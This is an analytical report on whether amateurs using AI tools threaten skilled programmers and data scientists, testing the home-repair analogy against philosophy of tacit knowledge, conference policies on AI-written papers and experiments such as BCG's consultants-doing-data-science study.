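# Does AI-assisted work threaten skilled trades? The comparison with amateur home repair

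## Where the home-repair comparison comes from and what it claims

People who write about AI tools for programming and data analysis often compare the users of those tools to homeowners who do their own repairs. They argue that electricians, plumbers and carpenters still have plenty of work, even though power tools, how-to videos and large home-improvement shops let millions of people hang shelves and change taps. Programmers and data scientists, they reason, should also still have plenty of work now that AI lets an office worker write a small program or analyse a year of customer records. Other writers use the same comparison to warn that an untrained person with an AI tool can damage a company's software or its decisions, much as an untrained person with a new saw can bring down a ceiling.

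Whether either conclusion follows depends on what kept the building trades in work while amateurs bought drills (if the trades did stay in work), and on whether the same cause applies when the work is code or data.

In this report, a *trade* is any occupation that requires a trained skill, whether manual, like an electrician's, or technical, like a data scientist's. A *task* is one piece of work, such as wiring a socket or cleaning a table of sales figures. A *job* is the set of tasks that someone pays a worker to do. *Displacement* is a fall in the work or pay available to skilled workers because a tool, or someone using it, now does their tasks. Displacement can therefore happen without layoffs if a trade's hourly rate drops.

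Amateurs and semi-amateurs can displace a trade in two ways. In *self-supply*, people do the work themselves, at home or inside a firm, instead of paying a specialist. In *entry*, less-trained workers start selling a service that only specialists could sell before. A homeowner who fixes his own tap but doesn't offer to fix the neighbours' is only supplying himself. An AI user might do either. A marketing manager who builds her own sales dashboard is supplying herself. If she resigns and builds dashboards for other companies at half the going rate, she is entering the trade, and evidence about homeowners doesn't apply to that case.

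### Carpentry for scientists

The comparison predates current AI tools. In *Scientific Software*, Wilson (2010) explained that he and his colleagues named their programming course for researchers Software Carpentry because it taught the equivalent of putting an extension on a house, whereas "engineering" would have suggested digging the Channel Tunnel. Wilson was writing about training rather than jobs. He complained that universities gave science students one generic programming course and left them to work out the rest, so laboratories threw away code whenever the graduate student who understood it moved on.

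Few of those scientists wanted to become good at programming for its own sake. Wilson (2013) reports in *Software Carpentry* that one participant said a person who wanted to be a programmer and not a chemist would have taken a different degree. That attitude separates do-it-yourself work from a craft. A woodworker cares about the joints as well as the table and expects the next table to be better, while someone doing DIY just wants a table. Much research code is DIY in this sense. An example is a script that cleans one laboratory's measurements, breaks now and then for reasons nobody can find, and works just well enough that no one will pay to replace it.

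Wilson also explains why a scientist might write poor code instead of ordering good code from professionals. Professional methods start by carefully stating requirements, and researchers, almost by definition, don't yet know what they are trying to do. Wilson's amateurs could also improve with training. Software Carpentry ran 91 workshops for more than 4,300 scientists in 2013, and an independent assessment in 2012 found that participants' test scores more than doubled. Later users of the comparison tend to treat the amateur's skill as fixed.

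### The citizen data scientist

In business, the amateur analyst acquired a title. The research firm Gartner (2015) predicted in January of that year that most business users would have self-service tools for preparing data by 2017. It also warned that fewer than one in ten self-service projects would have enough oversight to prevent harmful inconsistencies. By August "citizen data science" was on Gartner's "hype cycle", an annual chart of fashionable technologies. KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015) noted that the 2014 chart didn't have it, and credited Alexander Linden, a Gartner research director, with the suggestion that companies cultivate such people among business staff who had some data skills. (Woodie (2019), in *Are We Asking Too Much from Citizen Data Scientists?*, dates the coinage to 2016, which is a year too late.)

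Gartner (2017) defined a citizen data scientist as someone who builds models that use advanced diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive analytics, but whose main job is outside statistics and analytics. Forrester, a rival firm, observed that everyone was talking about the citizen data scientist but no one could define the term, then proposed "non-data scientist". A newer definition, in TDWI's *Citizen Data Scientist*, adds generative AI platforms to the list of tools. O'Reilly's *Citizen Data Science* points out that the label covers two rather different activities. Few people object when untrained colleagues make dashboards of bar charts. The dispute is about untrained colleagues who build predictive models, because companies then use the output to make decisions.

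KDnuggets' *The Mirage of a Citizen Data Scientist* (2016) took the warning side in that quarrel, using the example of an untrained pilot with an autopilot that works 90% of the time. Its two real cases are more instructive. In the first, the site ran its January Twitter data through IBM Watson Analytics, a semi-automated tool, and found that readers engaged most on Thursdays. The pattern did not hold in February, because a single popular tweet had produced it in January. The second case came from the writer's consulting work on early Alzheimer's disease, with about 100 patients and as many healthy controls. The first analysis found 13 biomarkers that separated the groups with 100% accuracy. The writer thought this too good to be true and asked for samples from different patients, where the biomarkers had little correlation with the first set. A beginner using the same software would have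 found the same 13 biomarkers and might well have trusted them.

Blackman and Sipes (2023), in *The Risks of Empowering "Citizen Data Scientists"*, give an example that is easier to check, in which 1% of a bank's transactions are suspicious. A model that labels every transaction innocent is right 99% of the time but finds none of the suspicious ones. A trained data scientist knows to resample the data or change the measure of success. Blackman and Sipes argued that a marketing director could not get this advice from the automated model-building software of the time, and they wanted experts to approve every model before a company used it.

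Those who saw little threat to specialists made their own comparisons. Nick Elprin, who runs a company that sells software to data scientists, told Woodie that the world needs both lifeguards and doctors, and that nobody goes to the lifeguard for surgery. Jignesh Patel, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and co-founder of a no-code analytics firm, wrote in TDWI's *What Generative AI Means for Data Jobs* that Squarespace made everyone good enough, but not great, at web design, and that generative AI will do the same for data work without threatening specialists. He supposes that generalists could handle 80% of data work and that companies would come to staff accordingly, with about 20% specialists.

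That ratio is less comforting than he makes it sound. If specialists do all the data work today and will do a fifth of it tomorrow, the total has to grow fivefold for them to have as much work as before. If they do half of it today, the total has to grow two and a half times. Growth on that scale may well happen, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Gartner's 2017 forecast had the same gap. Linden said that fewer data scientists would be needed for the same amount of work, and that every advanced project would still need one or two. Both statements can be true whether the number of data scientists rises or falls.

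Not everyone who encourages amateurs compares their work to home repair. Justin Evans, an executive in Samsung's advertising division with limited technical training, makes no such comparison in Columbia Magazine's *Think Like a Data Scientist* (2025). He says that people can take part in data science without writing code or knowing advanced statistics, since ChatGPT can clean up raw information and help with the analysis. The interview does mention a plumber, but as an amateur at data analysis who looks up incomes and homeownership rates by area to decide where to advertise. For more advanced projects, Evans says, people would want to partner with data experts.

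He judges amateur analysis by whether it beats the next best alternative. Here, that alternative is presumably a guess. The plumber was never going to hire a data scientist, so no data scientist loses anything.

### Autor's fuse box

The most developed version of the comparison comes from David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he asks whether human expertise becomes unnecessary once AI can supply expertise cheaply, and answers with a story about his house.

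Suppose he wants to replace a nineteenth-century fuse box with a modern circuit-breaker panel. He has never touched electrical pliers and owns no insulated gloves, but he has a free Saturday, a nearby Home Depot and dozens of how-to videos. Partway through, he discovers that his fuse box is not quite like the one in the video. He now risks a shock or an electrical fire, whether he carries on or tries to put everything back.

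He lacked *foundational expertise*, the basic training and judgment a person needs before a tool or an instruction is safe and useful to them. For Autor, this includes procedural knowledge (the practised steps for handling high-voltage circuits) and expert judgment, which is needed when the job departs from those steps. Much of that judgment is tacit knowledge, skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, so a video can't convey all of it. Autor's other example is a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer a great deal of time but could impale a home hobbyist.

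Autor concludes that tools often make expertise "more valuable by extending its efficacy and scope". Expertise earns a premium when a task requires it and few people have it. A tool that helps only electricians lets each of them get more done without making electricians less scarce. Autor asks whether the technologists who expect AI to outperform people also believe that Black & Decker tools make contractors' skills less valuable.

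The word "often" should give programmers only limited reassurance. Later in the essay, Autor grants that tools can encroach on their users' expertise and adds that the opposite is "just as often true", which makes the two outcomes equally common.

Autor's claim that tools are useless at best to people without relevant training also depends on the choice of example. He cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 51% of adult YouTube users called the site very important for working out how to do things they hadn't done before. Tradespeople cannot make up half of YouTube's adult audience, so plenty of amateurs evidently get something from the videos. They use them for jobs like replacing a light switch, which Autor also mentions, rather than for work on the fuse box.

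A further difficulty is that a video shows every viewer the same fuse box, while an AI system can respond to a description or photograph of the viewer's own. Autor knows that AI is more than "YouTube for white-collar professionals"; elsewhere in the essay he credits it with the ability to depart from a script and exercise expert judgment. The tool in his fuse-box story lacks that ability, which by his own account sets AI apart from earlier tools. He can still reply that advice is of limited use to someone who can't tell good advice from bad or handle the pliers. That reply is stronger for wiring, which requires manual skill, than for code.

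Autor hopes AI will let people with some training take on work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and programmers, partly because this would make expert services cheaper. He expects it to weaken the "monopoly power" of software engineers over computer code, but he thinks programmers might do well anyway because demand for code is almost limitless. He calls all this a scenario, not a forecast. Others have used the nail gun comparison without these qualifications. In *Vibe coding, vibe doctoring, vibe teaching*, vstrat describes a non-developer who programs with AI as "a person with a nail gun and no blueprints", and argues that professions will survive such people as restaurants survived home cooking.

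### Vibe carpentry

*Vibe coding* is a popular name for programming with the help of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Dash (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, notes that it lets many people make apps they couldn't otherwise have made. A LinkedIn post from June 2025 parodied the practice with a three-storey house frame collapsing in high winds. The caption proposed "vibe carpentry" as the equivalent of vibe coding, saying that it had let non-builders put up a home in a fraction of the time and cost, and that they had started another on the same site the next day.

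Pike (2025), in *Deconstructing the 'Vibe Carpentry' Comparison*, quotes the post and replies that vibe carpentry already exists as the DIY market, which he puts at $775 billion. Its customers wanted to fit ceiling fans and fix leaky faucets without waiting three weeks for a contractor to call back. He gives three reasons why houses mostly stay up. Modern tools expose mistakes quickly. Permits, complexity and the price of materials keep amateurs within what he calls the "ceiling fan zone". And amateurs work alongside professionals: "The DIY boom didn't kill contractors. It created better customers." Someone who has laid a floor, for example, understands why foundation work costs what it does.

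The claim about mistakes applies poorly to data and software, where errors can be harder to see than a crooked shelf. The mistaken Thursday finding at KDnuggets looked sound. CQUniversity's *'Vibe coding' is fun and easy, but there's a major catch* describes a household-expenses app that opens, records purchases and adds them up, but may miscalculate in some situations or leave the family's financial records where others can read them. Pike is right that AI tools can flag some errors as the user types, but the user still has to think to ask about the rest.

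His main example also fits poorly with the idea that professionals lose nothing. An operations manager who needs to automate inventory tracking would traditionally face a six-month wait and a $50,000 bill. With an AI coding tool, the manager builds something serviceable in a weekend and has the IT department check its security. Pike says developers can polish the prototype later. But developers lose much of a $50,000 project if the company would otherwise have paid for it. They lose nothing, and may gain some polishing work, if the request would have stayed in the backlog forever. The overall effect depends on which case is more common, which Pike doesn't estimate. He also offers no figures on contractors' employment or pay.

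Several of these writers have a commercial interest in the question. Pike was writing on the blog of Coder, a software vendor, and Patel and Elprin both have data products to sell. Refaat (2024), *I'm a Data Scientist. Low- and No-Code Tools Don't Threaten My Job*, appeared under a "Brand Studio" logo, a kind of label that usually marks sponsored content. A company that sells simplified tools has good reason to tell managers that amateurs can use them and to tell specialists not to worry. The people who warn have interests too; Blackman, for example, runs a consultancy on ethical risk. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but they do make the writers' agreement with one another weak evidence.

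The fullest recent case for staying calm comes from *Does Anyone Know a Good Software Engineer?* (2026), by a working programmer who writes as jsr6720. The post describes adding an outlet and patching drywall at home, and getting polite nods from the electricians and plumbers who come for the serious work. jsr6720 expects amateurs with AI to start many more software projects, then run into problems they need a professional to finish, like a homeowner who opens a wall and finds knob-and-tube wiring, an obsolete system of single wires strung between porcelain insulators. jsr6720 is "ecstatic" at the prospect, but adds in a footnote that he or she never begins a home repair without having a professional in mind who could come to the rescue.

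The warning is about harm and the reassurance is about jobs, so a person can accept both. The reassurance from jsr6720 depends on the warning being partly true, because the new work comes from half-finished and botched projects. Pike's depends on it being mostly false. If tools catch mistakes and amateurs keep to jobs like ceiling fans, few people will have to call a professional to fix their work.

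### The reassuring argument, premise by premise

Put together, these versions amount to one argument for the conclusion that amateurs with AI will not displace skilled workers. It has five premises.

1. Amateurs take only small jobs. This protects professionals if nobody would have paid for the small jobs, or if professionals don't depend on them. It is little comfort to an electrician who spends most of the week fitting ceiling fans.

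2. Amateurs lack the judgment for large jobs. Autor's fuse box is the standard illustration. The premise requires that AI does not supply the missing judgment, and that amateurs don't pick it up as they go along.

3. Cheaper work and botched work create demand for professionals. There are two mechanisms here. People start more projects when starting is cheap, and some of those projects need rescuing. Brikman (2026), in *What you can't vibe code*, says that even engineers who build a tool themselves to save money can end up paying the cost back tenfold, and that vibe coding makes the temptation stronger by cutting the initial cost. For skilled workers to gain, the extra projects and repairs have to outweigh the work that amateurs take away.

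4. Rules keep risky work with professionals. Pike points to building permits. MacKay, in *D-AI-Y*, leaves disposable apps to the amateur and keeps healthcare, finance and defence systems for professional vendors. Much software and most data analysis lie outside such fields, and no building inspector visits a spreadsheet.

5. The tool still needs a skilled user. A nail gun doesn't build a roof by itself. Of the functions that professional software vendors now perform, MacKay asks whether AI could do them all, and answers "Arguably yes", though he thought practical solutions were several years away. The other four premises concern what amateurs can do and what they leave for professionals. If this one fails, a company can hand the large job to the AI as well, and the limits of amateurs no longer protect anyone.

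## The difference between understanding a trade and performing it

Two premises of the reassuring argument are that amateurs lack the judgment for large jobs and that the tool still needs a skilled user. Both depend on what skilled workers have that well-informed people lack. Autor argues that much of it is tacit. Philosophers and sociologists disagreed about what this difference consists of long before AI could give advice on wiring.

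Two tasks make their accounts easier to compare. One is replacing an electrical panel, the job in Autor's essay. The other is a common problem in business analysis, in which a shop wants to know whether a discount raised sales, but its staff hand-picked the customers who got it.

### How each job goes wrong

An electrician could write down most of how to replace an electrical panel. The utility cuts the supply, because turning off the main switch in the house leaves the incoming wires live. The electrician checks a voltage tester on a live source, uses it on the dead panel, then checks it on the live source again in case it has failed. The thickness of each wire determines the largest breaker that can safely protect it. But stripping old, brittle wire without nicking it takes practice, and so does recognising an arrangement that the instructions don't cover.

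North American houses receive two live supplies that alternate in opposite directions. In some older wiring, two circuits, one from each supply, share a single return wire called the neutral, where their currents largely cancel. If an amateur connects both circuits to the same supply, the currents add up instead, and two 15-amp circuits can push 30 amps through a neutral meant for 15. Neither breaker trips, because the breakers are on the live wires, and each of those still carries no more than 15 amps. The neutral then overheats inside the wall while every lamp in the house works, so an amateur who doesn't know to look for a cable with two live wires and one neutral would think the job was done properly.

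Errors in the discount analysis are just as quiet. Suppose that average monthly spending per customer, in dollars, looks like this:

| | Two months before | Month before | Discount month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers the staff chose | 95 | 110 | 120 |
| All other customers | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The chosen customers already spent more than the others before the discount, so a beginner who reported the 40 dollar gap in the discount month as the discount's effect would be overstating it. The gap combines the effect on the people who got the discount with the gap that would have existed anyway, which statisticians call selection bias. A standard remedy, *difference in differences*, assumes that without the discount both groups' spending would have changed by the same amount. The chosen customers' spending rose by 10 dollars and the others' by 5, so the estimated effect is 5 dollars and the remaining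 35 dollars of the gap are selection bias.

A textbook can supply both that formula and a check, which is to run the same calculation on the two months before the discount, when the answer should be about zero. Here it is 13 dollars (a rise of 15 against 2), so the groups were already moving apart. Perhaps the staff picked customers whose spending was already climbing, in which case 5 dollars is too high and the discount may have done nothing. Or perhaps they picked people who had just had an unusually expensive month and would otherwise have spent less the next month, in which case 5 dollars is too low. Three months of figures can't show which happened, so the analyst has to ask the staff how they chose.

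The software reports no error at any stage. Telling it to control for everything can make the estimate worse. If the discount worked by bringing people in more often, adjusting for the number of visits removes part of the effect the shop wanted to measure. An amateur might notice an absurd result but could accept 40 dollars because it is plausible.

### Ryle's chess player

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) gives the best-known account of what the amateur lacks. In it, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly. Ryle concluded that *knowing how* to do something differs from *knowing that* something is the case, and that nobody can build a skill just by accumulating facts.

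His main argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant considering the right maxim first. A person can consider a maxim well or badly, because he has to find one that fits and see how it applies. To do that intelligently, he would have to consider another maxim first, and another before that, so he could never begin.

Ryle thought rules were useful to people who are still learning, and called them "banisters for toddlers". He also distinguished drill, which produces blind habits like a circus seal's tricks, from training, which teaches an army recruit to recognize and correct his own mistakes. A homeowner who copies a video wire by wire has had something like drill. He may reproduce every step correctly and still not notice that two of his own circuits share a neutral.

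Ryle considered the defence that a bad player would play well if he thought of the relevant maxim when he needed it. He replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of it then, and might not see how to apply it even if he did. A how-to video leaves the homeowner with both problems. An AI system that examines a photograph of his panel and warns him about the shared neutral solves the first, but he still has to find the right wires and connect them. In the discount analysis, the AI can also apply the maxim by writing and running the corrected calculation. Ryle's replies would then show that the manager lacks the skill, but not that the manager will get a wrong answer.

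### Stanley and Williamson's reply

According to Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, Ryle's view went largely unquestioned for a long time. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in a 2001 article, also called *Knowing How*, arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They started from the fact that "she knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form as "she knows where to catch the bus", and knowing where to catch the bus is plainly knowing a fact. On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride.

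They answered the regress with a point from the philosopher Carl Ginet. When a person turns a doorknob to leave a room, she uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, without reciting that fact to herself. If people can act on facts without first contemplating them, the regress never starts. Philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's argument, according to *Knowledge How* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

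An obvious difficulty is that someone can watch a good swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still sink. Stanley and Williamson replied that she has to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping it in the way that guides action. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this doesn't solve the problem. Alva Noë (2005) went further in *Against intellectualism*, arguing that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

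Both sides of the dispute expect the homeowner to struggle with the panel. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the electrician's skill consists of knowing facts, the homeowner can't learn those facts in the required way by reading them. The dispute matters more for people who know a trade but can't perform it. Stanley and Williamson mention a ski instructor who knows how to do a complex stunt that she can't do herself. By the same reasoning, an electrician whose hands have become too unsteady for wiring still knows how to replace a panel. Such people matter more once a machine can do the work, because they can direct it and recognise mistakes.

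### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was interested in why experts fail to explain their skills. He summarized his view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall. How sharply the cyclist must turn depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a learner who did know it couldn't calculate the turn in time.

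Polanyi's explanation is about attention. A carpenter driving a nail concentrates on the nail, and feels the hammer against his palm only as part of hitting it. A pianist who starts concentrating on her fingers may have to stop playing. An electrician likewise feels a wire seat properly in its terminal while thinking about the connection, and would struggle to describe the feeling to someone who had never had it. Owning the equipment doesn't help much without the skill. In Hungary, Polanyi watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

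Data analysis has a tacit side too, closer to Polanyi's example of a medical student looking at chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects the experts of inventing the rest. After some weeks of looking at X-rays and listening to the experts discuss them, the student begins to see the lungs. Similarly, an experienced analyst may distrust the jump in the discount figures from 95 to 110 before calculating anything.

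Tacit knowledge protects a trade less than it might seem to, because people sometimes find a way to make it explicit. Manufacturers print how tightly to turn the terminal screws, and a torque screwdriver clicks at the right point, so an amateur needs less feel for that step. A machine can also learn from examples, much as the medical student does, without anyone stating the rule. In 2014 Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of programming a computer to do what people can't explain. Language models avoided much of that difficulty by learning from large amounts of text and code. A model trained on thousands of worked analyses may pick up an analyst's habits of suspicion even if they are hard to teach in a video, but the feel of a wire is less likely to be in the text.

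### Fluent people who can't do the work

Some outsiders learn to talk about a trade so well that its members can't tell them from colleagues. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), call this *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a specialism's language without the ability to practise it. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work. They distinguish both from what a person can learn by reading, even from research papers, because outsiders learn which claims specialists take seriously by spending time talking with them.

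Collins is his own best example, having spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their mathematics or building their detectors. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist from the field each answered seven questions about it, and nine gravitational-wave researchers tried to pick out the physicist from the written answers. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins. The test was small and involved one man with unusually long exposure to the field, but it shows that someone who can't do the work can still give good answers to technical questions about it.

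A building manager who has spent fifteen years around electricians may have this kind of expertise. She couldn't fit the panel, but she might ask whether any of the circuits share a neutral. In the shop, a marketing director who has sat through years of meetings with analysts might ask who chose the customers. Either question would expose the error, and asking it takes no manual skill or programming. The home-repair comparison makes this easy to miss because it draws attention to manual skill.

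Interactional expertise was never enough to replace the specialist, because someone still had to do the job. That is still true of the panel, but the marketing director can now give the calculation for the discount analysis to an AI system and question the result as she would have questioned an analyst's. This makes her a more serious rival to the data scientist than the novice described in warnings about citizen data scientists. People like her are much rarer than novices, though, and she needed years of contact with analysts to gain her expertise.

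### Confidence from watching and from asking

Amateurs would do less damage if they knew which jobs were beyond them. Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien tested one reason they might not in *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), a set of six experiments with 2,225 participants. In an online experiment with 1,003 people, some watched a video of a performer pulling a tablecloth out from under dishes, while others read instructions for the trick or thought about doing it. People who watched the video 20 times were more confident that they could do the trick than people who watched it once. Reading or thinking for longer didn't raise confidence in the same way.

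Kardas and O'Brien then checked whether the confidence was justified. In an experiment with 193 people, those who watched a dart-throwing video 20 times expected to score higher than those who watched it once, but they threw no better. The results were similar for the moonwalk and a computer game. Repeated viewing helped people keep track of the steps but didn't teach them how the steps feel. People who had watched a juggler became less confident after holding the juggling pins, even without juggling.

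This fits the fuse box well, because a homeowner may know every step in the video and have no idea how stiff the cable is. The correction fits too, because he handles the cable before he finishes the job. Most homeowners pause a video and follow along, though, which the experiments didn't let people do. The experiments also have little bearing on the discount analysis, where there is nothing to handle. A manager who asks an AI system for an estimate gets the finished work without experiencing the difficulty of doing it.

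Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa, Salla Nicholls and colleagues studied something closer to the manager's position in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026). In their first study, 246 people used AI to answer 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. In most studies of self-assessment, the weakest performers overrate themselves the most, but that pattern disappeared here and overestimation was common at every level.

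The size of the error depends on the tool. If a current model gets nearly every problem right, users who expect a high score will be correct, whether or not they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Their confidence would then be a guess about the model that happens to be accurate, and they would be wrongly confident about the answers it still gets wrong. The result from a multiple-choice test also may not apply to a sales analysis, where the manager never gets a score.

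### Results that their authors can't explain

The home-repair comparison assumes that explanations are easy to get and the work is hard to do. Anyone can learn from a video how a panel works, but few people can install one. AI has produced the opposite situation in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a person can submit an expert result without being able to explain it.

The change is clearest at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 meeting say that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their own result or say what to try next. The organisers also worried about the number of submissions. The 2025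 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800, and they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC then listed 1,665. That total doesn't show how many authors understood their papers, since AI also speeds up the work of people who do.

STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use language models if they disclose any substantive use. It requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the contents, and limits each person to five submissions. Authors must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the problem, why the result is interesting, the ideas behind the proof and how they overcame the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk. The video can't be used to correct an error or add a missing proof. If no video arrives by the deadline, the organisers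 treat the paper as withdrawn.

The rules are not entirely clear about how much the video counts. According to the explanation of the policies, the committee is still evaluating the paper, with the video as an aid. According to the instructions, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. They could therefore reject a correct and important theorem because its author explained it badly. Fortnow (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, expects the videos to confirm that at least one author understands each paper and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries that reviewers who judge the talk will penalise non-native English speakers.

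Ryle would have worried that an author can recite a proof without understanding it, just as his chess player could recite every maxim without playing well. The videos were due two weeks after the papers, which is enough time for an AI system to teach an author the argument and help her rehearse it. If she comes to understand it, STOC has the speaker it wanted, one who can answer questions in Atlanta. If she has only learned the script, a recording may not reveal it, because she doesn't have to answer questions during it, as Collins did with the physicists.

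A proposal on hiring comes closer to testing what Ryle meant. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty on how departments should choose new colleagues. It recommends that they consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. It also recommends that they examine how thoroughly the candidate understands those works, for example through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or longer interviews with more mathematics in them. At a blackboard, a committee can change an assumption and ask what happens to the proof. Ryle gives an everyday example of this kind of test. A man can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. But if someone tells him how far a village on the way is from Henley and he can't work out how far it is from Oxford, he doesn't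 really possess the knowledge, because he has it only as a museum has its exhibits and can't use it as he would in a workshop.

Fortnow doubts the other evidence that departments use. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, which hides who did what. Once committees judge people by their AI disclosures, people will write the disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly. And many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-written. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that limiting an application to three papers is already common in Europe. The limit addresses the counting of papers, but committees still have to decide how to value a proof that the applicant understands perfectly but didn't devise. Huiberts describes this as one of the uncertainties among job-seekers. A chalk talk can't settle it either, since understanding a proof and finding one are different abilities.

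Someone still has to explain what the AI produces. After OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written proofs in October, Gasarch (2026) wrote in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objects to a Caltech event at which participants prompt AI models to solve open research problems, with $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, because mathematicians will have to verify the results and make them understandable without pay or credit. In jsr6720's version of the home-repair comparison, finishing what amateurs start is good business for professionals, but the mathematicians would not be paid for it.

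They may not keep that work. Gasarch also reports that Fortnow asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a more readable version of one of the October proofs and got one. If AI can write both the proof and the explanation, a clear explanation is no longer evidence that a human understands the proof, which is a good reason to question candidates in person.

Mathematics has an advantage over the panel and the discount because a program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof. An author who understands none of the proof can still have a correct theorem, provided that someone has translated the statement into Lean's language accurately. The shop has no such program. A calculation can be free of mistakes and still compare the wrong customers, and a marketing director who can't explain where the 40 dollars came from has no way to find out that the figure should have been closer to 5.

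## How well amateurs do specialist work with AI

Researchers have tested amateurs by giving them work outside their own occupation and letting some of them use AI. The results vary widely. On one task, management consultants who had never written a program came fairly close to professional data scientists with AI. In a medical trial, members of the public who used a chatbot identified illnesses no better than people without one, even though the same chatbots were nearly always right when given the whole case.

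### Consultants doing data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the home-repair comparison. In March and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, to work either with ChatGPT (GPT-4) or without AI. About half dropped out, at similar rates in both groups, leaving 487. More than 60% of the consultants had never programmed or knew only the basics. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the same work without AI.

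Everyone received 15 to 20 minutes of training. The AI users practised writing prompts for technical problems, while the others practised using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The consultants without AI were much like Autor's homeowner with his how-to videos, because they had plenty of good instructions written by other people for other problems. The difference between the groups measures how much AI helps beyond such instructions.

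Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each.

- **Coding.** Consultants received two messy files about customers, orders and products. They had to write code in the programming language Python to remove junk and duplicate entries, join the files and find the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period. Wiles and colleagues had planned to mark the final list right or wrong, but so few people got it right that they scored the share of ten necessary steps instead, with more weight on the harder ones.
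- **Statistics.** Consultants looked for mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpreted graphs and answered questions about probability. Data scientists had ranked the questions by difficulty, and harder ones earned more marks.
- **Prediction.** Consultants used past results of international football matches to work out how predictable each match was. Many methods are reasonable here, so the score was the average distance between a consultant's figures and those of whichever data scientist came closest.

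The researchers designed all the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a consultant simply handed them over. The table shows how many percentage points average scores fell below the data scientists' benchmark.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | With AI, consultants who could already code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

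AI helped most with coding. *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that consultants who had never coded reached 84% of the benchmark with AI and 29% without it. One AI user said, "I've become a coder now and I don't know how to code". Many of those without AI did little more than open the files and tidy the first few columns.

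Partial marks make the AI users' work look more useful than it would be in an office. Only five of the 167 AI users who submitted code had correctly listed the five best customers by the end of the 90 minutes, and nobody without AI had. The finding that AI users coded about as well as data scientists is also imprecise, because only about 30 data scientists did that task. The results are compatible with AI users matching them or scoring 30 points lower.

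The gains were much smaller on the other tasks. AI raised scores on the probability questions by only 7 points, which left consultants about 15 points short of the benchmark. On the prediction task, people who had never coded gained 9 points, which could be due to chance. Sack and colleagues explain that ChatGPT was likely to give an answer that missed the aim of the task if a consultant pasted in the whole question without breaking it up or clarifying the goal, and that AI users were more likely to be led astray than those without AI. AI users still did better on average, and were 15 percentage points more likely to choose a machine-learning method and apply it properly. The scoring may also explain some of the remaining gap, because it penalises consultants who found a good method that none of the data scientists had used.

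The benchmark also favors the amateurs because the data scientists had no AI. An employer choosing between a consultant and a data scientist would normally give AI to both. The experiment doesn't measure the gap in that case, and it could be much wider.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, such as how likely a fair coin is to land heads three times in a row. The AI users did no better than the others. People who had done the coding task did no better on the coding question than people who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it. The results are good evidence that a consultant can produce an analysis without learning how to do one. They are weaker evidence about whether AI users would learn over months, because participants spent at most three hours on the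 tasks and nobody had told them a test was coming.

The consultants who used AI did come away with more trust in ChatGPT. They rated GPT-4's chances of solving four problems 5 to 10 points higher than the other consultants did, although it couldn't solve any of them. One of the problems was finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe.

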